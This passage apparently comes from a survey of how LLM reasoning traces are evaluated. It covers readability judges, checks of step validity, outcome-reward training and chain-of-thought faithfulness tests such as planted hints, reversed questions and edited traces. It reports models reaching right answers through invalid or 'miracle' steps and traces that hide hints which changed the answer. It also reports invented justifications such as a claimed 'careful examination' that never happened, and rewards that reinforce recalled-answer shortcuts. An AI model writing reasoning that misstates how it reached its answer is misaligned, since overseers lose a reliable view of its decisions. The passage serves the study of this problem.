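| GPT-3.5-turbo | Coherence | 0.19 | 43.4% | 26.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Readability | 0.26 | 53.3% | 29.0% | 17.7% |

The readability result is more convincing than the coherence result. All the win rates correspond to whole numbers out of 255, so each judge probably compared 255 pairs in each setup. On that assumption, the lead in readability is too large to be luck in any of the nine combinations. For coherence, the closest result was 125 wins to 100, and two equally good methods would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

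The judges disagreed a lot about how often the pairs differed at all. GPT-4o called three fifths of the pairs a tie on coherence, while GPT-4.1 called only about a ninth a tie. All three judges also come from OpenAI, so the nine combinations are less varied than they sound. Including a judge from another developer, or a few people, would have been more reassuring.

In one printed example of these gains, a color indicator turns red in vinegar, and the color disappears when someone adds ammonia. Both traces explain in four steps that the ammonia neutralized the acid. The judge found the logic equally good but preferred the SC-Align trace for its concise phrasing and lack of redundancy. The two traces make the same points in the same order, and the steps total 35 words in the SC-Align trace and 37 in the other.

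In another example, the question is why a tree branch floats. The SC-Align trace starts well, stating that air-filled spaces lower the density of wood and that things less dense than water can float. Its third step is that a floating object demonstrates buoyancy, and its fourth is that the branch floats because wood is buoyant. These last two steps are circular. The judge still described both traces as complete and coherent, and preferred this one for its clearer phrasing. The answer is right and the text reads smoothly, so the readability rating is reasonable, but when rating coherence the judge missed a weakness that a careful reader would probably notice.

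### Method names in the judge's prompt

Gains of 0.15 and 0.22 points are small enough that the name "SC-Align" could have caused them, if the prompt's name field showed it to the judges.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured how large such effects can be. He asked three recent models to rate the writing in four documents he had written from 0 to 10, changing only the filename in the prompt, such as "Document", "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Claude". Across 10,944 ratings, labels naming an AI model shifted the average score by 0.09 to 0.20 points, depending on the judge. That is about the size of the gains from SC-Align. For one judge and one document, the difference between two labels reached 0.85 points.

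Other experiments also found that labels bias model judges. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had three models rate 30 blog posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. False labels moved the ratings by up to 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Labels can bias ratings without naming a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as someone else's, when the quality was the same. *BiasScope* (2026) lists another bias, in which a judge rates identical text differently when it is described as an improved or polished version. This bias seems especially relevant here because the name "SC-Align" might suggest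 such a version.

None of this proves that a label caused the gains. In Popov's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred documents with an AI label, while the other two models marked them down. By contrast, all three judges that rated SC-Align favored it, which is a little easier to explain if the traces really were more readable. Rerunning the comparison with the names removed would take very little work and would show whether a label caused the gains.

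The judges may also have seen the reference chain, since the paper is inconsistent about this. If they did, their readability ratings might partly reflect how closely each trace resembled this example of good reasoning. That would give SC-Align an advantage, because it selects traces for a kind of similarity to the reference chain.

### How much of the link is built in

The reported link between the Alignment Score and readability would be partly circular even if the judge were perfectly blind. An LLM judge chose reference chains that it found readable and coherent, and traces get a higher Alignment Score when they resemble those chains. An LLM judge using the same criteria then found the higher-scoring traces slightly more readable and coherent, as one would expect.

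The circularity is only partial. The score does not compare wording, so a trace could match a very readable reference and still be badly written. The finding that some of the judged quality carries over is therefore real, if modest. But it doesn't establish that selecting by the Alignment Score would improve readability without highly rated references. A useful control would be to score the traces against references that have the right answer but got low ratings from the judge. If selecting by that score improved readability just as much, the quality of the references would not be the explanation.

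A similar but weaker issue affects accuracy. Every reference chain ends in the right answer. If the score partly measures imitation, stronger models may score higher because they follow examples better.

Wang and colleagues say they evaluated none of the models that wrote the reference chains. That is true of the eight main models, but GPT-5, one of the three newer models they evaluated, wrote some of the references. This could favor GPT-5, because its traces might resemble its own references. There is no sign of this in the scores, since GPT-5's ordinary traces had the same average Alignment Score as those of GPT-5-mini, which wrote none of the references.

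The traces were also unusually tidy because the prompt asked for only a few short sentences. The judges therefore chose between two traces that were both easy to read, and even the worse group averaged over 8 out of 10. A reasoning model's trace on a hard problem can be very different, with thousands of words, reversals and many abandoned ideas. The study can't show whether readability would be a better or worse guide for such traces, because it never compares a clear trace with a confusing one.

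Wang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the score may favor some styles of reasoning over others that are just as valid, and that the LLM judges may have stylistic biases. They have not tested the score on open-ended tasks such as writing code. They also warn that a high score guarantees neither truth nor safety, and that it is not enough on its own for high-risk uses such as medicine. People who cite the correlation of 0.88 as a reason to trust readable traces are claiming more than the researchers did.

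### A study that would settle the matter

Much of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The first step, which needs no new traces, would be to calculate for each model separately how well the Alignment Score, judged readability and judged coherence predict whether an answer is right. The 1,024 existing questions are enough to detect even a weak relationship, because with one trace per question, about 780 traces would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1. It would also be worth repeating the calculation for questions of similar difficulty.

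The people rating readability should not know which model or method produced a trace, what its Alignment Score is, or whether its answer is right. Several people should rate each trace to show how much they agree, and some of them should know the subject well. Half of the pairs could have the same final answer and half different answers. If people prefer the higher-scoring trace only when its answer is also better, they may be reacting to the answer rather than to how clearly the model explained it. The sample should include long, messy traces as well as neat four-sentence ones. LLM judges could rate the same traces under the same conditions to show whether they are an acceptable substitute for human readers.

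Neither the ratings nor the Alignment Score can measure faithfulness, so researchers would need to test it separately. For a sample of the same traces, they could change or remove a step, let the model continue and record whether the answer changes. They could also put a hint in the prompt and check whether it changes the answer and whether the trace mentions it. Comparing these results with the ratings would show whether the readable traces are more faithful. If they were no more faithful than the confusing ones, readability would not be evidence of faithfulness for those models and questions, even if it predicted accuracy well.

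## Checking whether coherent reasoning is correct reasoning

Wang and colleagues checked whether the models' answers were right, but not whether each step was valid. A model can reach a right answer through coherent but invalid steps, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Researchers have to check the steps as well to find out how often this happens.

### Ways to check steps

A program can check every step of a reasoning trace if the problem is formal enough. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. In one, the goal is to find the total number of organs in a salt marsh where manatees live. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). The marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The program checks that each step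 uses the right earlier quantities and gets the arithmetic right, and that the trace ends with the quantity to be found.

The checker is sometimes too strict. For example, it rejects a trace that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea. A mathematician might accept this substitution, because the problem states that there are as many manatees as salivary glands. The checker can also be too lenient. It ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still have the wrong answer.

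Reasoning in ordinary language has to be translated into a formal language before a program can check it. For proofs, mathematicians often use a programming language called Lean. *ProofGap* (2026) turns single steps of written solutions into statements to prove in Lean, and *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model on a checker's feedback about the model's intermediate steps. According to an article in Nature, researchers consider Lean safer than an LLM checker, which can miss many errors and report some that don't exist. But Lean checks only the translation, so a mistranslated step can pass when the original is wrong. A step can also be valid even if a model fails to prove it. Every step in the ProofGap test has a known proof, so a model that fails all eight attempts at a step has failed to prove a valid one.

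Experts can check a proof as written. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs by AI models. The scale ran from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a fundamental failure of logic and 0.9 for a slip in the explanation. Grading took over 1,000 hours, or at least 45 minutes per proof. Experts also have to decide which gaps matter. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which graders accepted proofs with minor flaws that looked easy to fix, and some proofs were borderline by that standard.

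A cheaper option is a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step of a reasoning trace. It can grade thousands of traces, but it may learn what valid steps usually look like without learning to check whether a step is valid.

### Right answers from invalid steps

Models often reach right answers through invalid steps on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites the ProcessBench benchmark, in which up to 51.8% of right answers to olympiad-level questions had invalid traces.

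Puduppully and colleagues measured how this share changes with difficulty. They trained a small model only on valid traces, for problems that needed up to 15 operations. The share of its right answers with invalid traces was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Good reasoning on familiar problems was therefore a poor guide to the model's reasoning on harder ones, even though its training did not reward invalid traces.

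The program marked 750 traces as invalid even though they reached the right answer on problems with 23 operations. Of these, 384 passed every check of format, naming and arithmetic, and the program found their mistakes only by comparing them with the problem. Nearly all the others didn't fit the expected format, and some of those may have contained sound reasoning. The exact rate of invalid reasoning behind right answers is therefore debatable, and this tiny model's rate doesn't carry over to a leading model.

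In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with outcome-based rewards and sorted the errors in the reasoning behind its right answers into six kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
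| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A careful reader could notice a miracle step from the text alone, because the answer appears without a derivation. The other five kinds, which make up 110 of the 131 cases, could all occur in a trace that reads smoothly.

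Mang and colleagues suspected that when the model wrote a miracle step, it could already produce the right answer without reasoning. They asked it for answers alone and looked at its 64 most likely responses. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other errors. On one benchmark, whose answers range from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model may have memorized some answers during training. But the evidence is correlational, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts could contribute.

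They also tested stronger models, all from 2025, on 32 questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose questions for which every correct answer from their small model had come from flawed reasoning.

### What step graders react to

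Step graders are supposed to catch such errors. One that Mang and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.38. F1 combines the share of flawed traces that a grader flags with the share of flagged traces that are flawed, and a perfect grader scores 1. A grader with a separate rubric for each problem scored 0.69.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a grader's input affect its scores by hiding or changing them. A model wrote several solutions to each math question, and the grader chose the one it scored highest. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks, for two pairs of solver and step grader.

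| What the grader saw | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no choice) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

When the graders were not shown the question, they kept 81% of their benefit for the Qwen model and 77% for the Llama model. Xu and colleagues conclude that graders mostly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. That is reasonable, but a solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a grader might work out much of the question from it. The graders also used the question when they had it. Showing them the wrong question removed half the benefit for Qwen and all of it for Llama, and changing the numbers in the question changed their scores considerably.

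A grader that relies on internal consistency would miss the error in a trace that misreads the question but is otherwise correct. If the question gives a 30% discount and the trace correctly calculates a 20% discount, the error shows only when the trace is compared with the question.

Other tests found weaknesses that vary from grader to grader. *EST-PRM* (2026) covered five graders and 4,687 traces, and made changes that did not affect whether the reasoning was correct. Some graders were most sensitive to position and others to inflated step counts, and the most accurate grader on ordinary traces was not always the most robust. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two graders reliably ignored changes of style but detected faulty logic inconsistently. A high score from a step grader is therefore some evidence of validity, but people should test the grader on the kinds of error they care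 about.

### Whether rewarding right answers improves the steps

Outcome-based reinforcement learning ignores the steps, but it could still improve them if good steps lead to right answers more often. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, tested this on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using grade-school math problems. GPT-4o translated each trace into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and looked for four kinds of error:

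- a false premise, such as misreading the problem
- a false rule, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a necessary step
- a mistake in arithmetic
- a wrongly formatted answer

They called a trace coherent if it had none of these. In one of their examples, 40% of 200 students like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. A trace that adds 80 and 60 to get 140 has no arithmetic mistake, but it breaks a rule by counting 40 students twice.

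On problems that only the trained model got right, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% for the original model. However, the study counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was right, so the original model's wrong answers guaranteed it a score of 0%. On problems that both models got right, up to 96% of the trained model's traces were coherent, which was also better than the original model. This comparison is fairer, but it depends on GPT-4o's labels, which were only 57.8% accurate on a set of human-labeled traces. Half of that set had no errors, so always answering "no errors" would have been about 50% accurate.

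Samineni and colleagues warn that local coherence does not make a whole solution valid. A proof about all whole numbers might handle the even ones correctly but omit the odd ones. Each step would follow from the last, so a search for mistakes in the written steps could easily find none. Training can reduce visible slips without teaching a model to cover every case, because the reward depends only on the answer. The distinction between local coherence and validity is sound, but the experiment did not measure coherence in wrong solutions, so it couldn't show that coherence rises in them.

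Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They prove that rewarding right answers favors correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. Suppose 40% of a model's traces are valid, and 90% of the valid traces and 50% of the invalid ones end in the right answer. The average reward is then 0.66, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. The scoring method DeepSeek used subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so valid traces score about +0.51 on average and invalid ones about −0.34. Training therefore makes valid reasoning more common.

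The average can hide a shortcut that works well, though. Suppose the invalid traces include 20% of all traces in which the model recalls the answer and is right 95% of the time, and another 40% in which it makes ordinary mistakes and is right 27.5% of the time. Invalid traces are still right half the time overall, so the theorem applies. But the traces with recalled answers score about +0.61, which is higher than valid reasoning, so training reinforces them more strongly.

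Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their CoT-Pass@K also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. With enough attempts, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead for every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high school math competition. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam was released after the original model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics problems.

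The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, running it several times on each trace and checking its judgments by hand on some of the hardest problems. They counted reasoning as correct only if it was both accurate and complete, so if the original model tended to leave out more steps, part of the gap might reflect how fully each model wrote out its work. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the researchers also found many cases by hand where the original model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

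When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers that also had correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 training steps, the model got most of the easy training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### Two measures that are not validity

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found less benefit from outcome-based rewards, but they measured something else:

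- Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and compare the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full trace. CIR is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is close to 0.
- Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace contains enough to settle the answer. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if it gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't.

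Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry problems and matrix puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the model probably never needed the reasoning trace.

A high SR doesn't show that the steps are valid, because a trace can be a clear argument for a wrong answer. A low SR is more informative, since it suggests that the trace is too vague for another model to reach a definite answer from it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, hiding the question made little difference. They saw this as a fault in the graders, while Yu and colleagues, with this measure, count the same result as a strength of the trace.

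Yu and colleagues then added SR or CIR to the reward for a right answer. With equal weights, a right answer earns 2 points if SR is 1 and 1 point if SR is 0. A wrong answer with an SR of 1 also earns 1 point, so this reward doesn't measure validity either. Training on one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers measured SR again with restatements removed, and the improvement remained. They also improved low scores by training the model on a few clear traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with low scores, 64 examples raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4.

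The optimistic and pessimistic findings are therefore mostly compatible. Wen and colleagues tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning was correct on competition math, where answers are hard to find without working through the problem. Yu and colleagues tested whether models used their reasoning traces, mainly with a model about a tenth of that size and on tasks that often needed no written reasoning. A model that recalls an answer and then writes a correct proof would score well on CoT-Pass@K and badly on CIR. The two groups disagree about how much to expect from answer-only rewards, but even Wen and colleagues, who reported the more favorable results, found many flawed traces after training.

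Rewarding the steps as well as the answer seems to help. Mang and colleagues trained a model with their rubric grader, which scores the whole trace from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and the share of 2024 AIME questions that the model answered correctly with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and judged these results, but a human check found no sign that it favored the rubric-trained model. Still, 17.6% of the right answers that the grader scored 10 had flawed reasoning.

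### Proofs by stronger models

More recent models write much better proofs. In July 2025, several solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the university-level test by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts scored 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's at 0.9 or higher. The rate varied greatly by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem in differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard method, but only 27.3% in combinatorics, where they more often need a new construction.

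Better proofs can still be hard to check. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician who helps run a test of AI on research problems, said his team had learned "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results" (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Scientific American).

LLM judges also have trouble telling correct proofs from flawed ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had already graded. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The judges sometimes repeated a flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes invented a missing justification without reporting the gap. A judge that fills gaps this way will probably find a proof more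 coherent than it is.

In one prompt, the researchers use this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed more than trivial repairs. Asking for stricter checking can make judges less accurate. A prompt that required step-by-step grading led models to reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that judges that look at one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

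### How much coherence should change a reader's mind

Suppose that 70% of a model's traces are valid, and that 95% of the valid traces and 80% of the invalid ones read coherently. These numbers are invented, but they fit the finding that many invalid traces look fine. Out of 1,000 traces, a reader would see:

| | Reads coherently | Reads incoherently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 665 | 35 | 700 |
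| Invalid | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Of the 905 coherent traces, 665 are valid, or about 73%, which is only 3 percentage points above the 70% rate for all traces. Of the 95 incoherent traces, 35 are valid, or about 37%, which is 33 points below that rate. Incoherence is much stronger evidence that a trace is invalid than coherence is that it is valid, because invalid traces are four times as likely as valid ones to be incoherent, while valid traces are only about 1.2 times as likely as invalid ones to be coherent.

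Real results can show a similar pattern. On the 23-operation problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, 68% of the traces that reached the right answer were valid. Among those that also passed the format, naming and arithmetic checks, 81% were valid. Traces that failed those checks were invalid by definition. In the test by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts accepted 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick, acting as a judge, accepted 90.2%. Even if the model accepted every proof that the experts did, its approval would raise the chance that a proof was good only from 67.7% to 75%.

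In the invented example, only 60 of the 300 invalid traces are incoherent, so a reader who checks only incoherent traces will miss the other 240. Incoherence also becomes a weaker warning sign as models improve. If 98% of traces were valid and the other two rates stayed the same, about 92% of incoherent traces would be valid.

Incoherence is also a poor sign of invalid reasoning when valid traces often look incoherent. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* points out that leaving out a step can make the next one incoherent even though it is still valid. Experts often skip steps, and a capable model may too. If 80% of both valid and invalid traces read coherently, then whether a trace is coherent gives no information about whether it is valid.

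The pattern can reverse. Suppose that 60% of valid traces read coherently but only 5% of invalid ones do, perhaps because mistakes in that kind of problem usually lead to an obvious contradiction. If 70% of all traces are valid, a coherent trace would have a 97% chance of being valid and an incoherent one about 50%, so coherence would be the more useful signal. To find out which pattern applies, someone would have to check the steps in a sample of traces from the same model and kind of question, including traces that read well.

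## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Checking the steps of the answer-key trace for 16/64 would not reveal the note that determined its answer, so researchers also have to experiment on the model. They plant a similar note, ask the same question in reverse, edit the trace, or look for the answer inside the model before the trace ends.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

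The best-known hint study came from Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in April 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, perhaps because arguing for a suggested answer takes more words than mentioning the suggestion.

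Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt.

| What the hint claimed | Times the model switched to the hinted answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
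| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate also varied by model, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his grader had a looser standard, and the model may have changed between the two studies. Other hints or another grader could have produced a very different number from the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that figure is not a general rate of faithfulness.

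Young's results depend heavily on the grader. The rates above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted any trace with certain keywords and sent the rest to three other LLM judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9% instead of 68.3%. Graders disagree about whether it counts when a trace mentions the professor but then presents the answer as the result of independent work.

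Some switches may also be unrelated to the hint. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the target option to the top of the list, and the models switched to it in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If answers change that often for incidental reasons, such changes could make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the table's first row. The traces from those runs would count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

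### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. Any written account of a transformer's parallel computation must leave things out, so in their view a missing hint may only show that the trace is incomplete.

They gave hint tests to three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and at least 80% of the traces failed. They then put the failed traces through two other tests:

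- In the filler test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. A trace passed if this changed the answer.
- In the unlearning test, they trained the model to forget one step of the trace at a time. A trace passed if forgetting any step changed the answer that the model gave without a trace.

With the professor hint, 65% to 94% of Llama-3.2-3B's failed traces passed the unlearning test, depending on the question set. For Gemma-3-4B, the range was 0% to 34%. Fewer traces passed the filler test, about 20% to 40% for Llama-3.2-3B and mostly under 20% for the other two models. A later version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava (2026), adds reasoning models and again reports that, in some models, over half of the failed traces passed another test.

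Passing these tests doesn't show that a trace gives the real reason for an answer. One influential step is enough to pass the unlearning test, and neither test checks what the trace leaves out.

In a third, more informative experiment, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave them back to the model with the original question and no hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with a trace it wrote without the hint, and 35% with a trace it wrote after seeing the hint. The second trace's own effect is then 25 percentage points. If adding the hint but keeping the first trace gives a probability of 30%, the hint's direct effect is 20 points. With the professor hint, the effect of the trace was distinguishable from zero for every model and set of questions. When data tags contained the answer, the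 direct effect was generally larger.

So the hint led the model to write an argument for the suggested answer, and that argument then influenced the model's choice. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets three requirements for a faithful trace: it must contain the relevant information, it must help cause the answer, and the prompt must not affect the answer except through the trace. The experiment is good evidence that these traces met the second requirement, but the direct effects show that they often failed the third.

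Zaman and Srivastava also introduced a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those in which it also mentioned the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the model mentioned the hint in 2 of 20 such traces, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.97.

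With the professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two kinds of hint, it was barely higher than faithful@1. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rise as a sign of incompleteness, because the models can mention the hint given more attempts. But the formula guarantees a rise whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't. A model whose traces omit the hint nine times out of ten would still score high at k = 16. Most readers see only one trace, so faithful@1 is the relevant score for them.

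The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to disclose every critical cause, so they count a trace that omits a decisive hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava use a narrower definition, and they say in the 2026 version that they do not claim all traces are faithful. They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of a trace false. But the hint's influence may be the most important fact for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, and a trace that omits it is misleading whether or not it is called unfaithful.

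### Asking the question both ways

Hints are artificial, so it is useful to find unfaithful traces without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did this with 4,834 pairs of ordinary factual questions. For example, a pair might ask whether book A is longer than book B, and then whether book B is longer than book A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes".

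When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the lengths as over 800 pages and about 700, and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages and again answered yes. Each trace is short, clear and consistent with its own numbers, so only someone who reads both would notice a problem.

Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

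1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to similar questions leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 1.84% without extended thinking, 0.04% (two pairs) with a small thinking budget and 0.25% with the largest budget. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer with the small budget, but with the largest it wrote more and invented reasons for an answer.

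These rates can't be compared directly with the hint results for the same model, although they look far better. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which no bias affected the result. Arcuschin and colleagues' test also can't detect a model that answers both questions correctly but for reasons it doesn't write down, so they describe consistency between the two questions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

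The lowest rates are also hard to interpret because some questions are ambiguous. In an earlier version of the study, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous pairs. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is higher than several models' rates of unfaithful pairs. One pair counted against Claude is about the area of a Venezuelan city, for which sources give two very different figures.

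Another possible explanation is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. Its written reasoning would then accurately reflect how it reached each answer, even though the recalled facts were inconsistent. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used latitude to conclude that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little between continents.

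Arcuschin and colleagues also examined one Llama model's internal activity before it began its written reasoning. From this activity, they could predict much of the model's tendency to answer "yes" to a given type of question, which suggests that some of the bias comes before the reasoning. This is a correlation, though, and doesn't prove that the activity caused the answers.

The same study looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2. When that failed, it wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward. Its answer, n = 1, is right, but the written reasoning contains no such examination.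 In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid.

Such shortcuts were about 17 percentage points more common in ordinary models than in reasoning models. They clearly show that the steps were invalid, but they are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model might overlook a mistake while writing and still recognize it when asked about that step. The claim of a careful examination is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model almost certainly didn't do that work.

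### Editing or cutting the trace

A more direct test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this test, including inserting mistakes, removing steps, rewording the text and making the model answer early. If the answer changes, it depended on the trace in some way, but if it stays the same, the model may not have needed the altered part.

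However, an unchanged answer is often ambiguous. Suppose a researcher edits the common-factor trace to say that 64 ÷ 16 = 5, and the model still answers 1/4. The trace would count as unfaithful, but the model may have noticed the error. Answering 1/5 would pass the test, even though it would be worse behavior. The model also didn't write the false step, so its response may be weak evidence about the traces it does write.

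Because of such problems, some people think the case against traces is overstated. People also leave things out when they explain their decisions, and we don't usually stop listening to them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a related argument, that other methods of explaining models also struggle with faithfulness and give less expressive explanations. This is a good reason to keep reading traces, since even an incomplete one may contain useful clues, but it doesn't justify believing a particular trace because it reads well.

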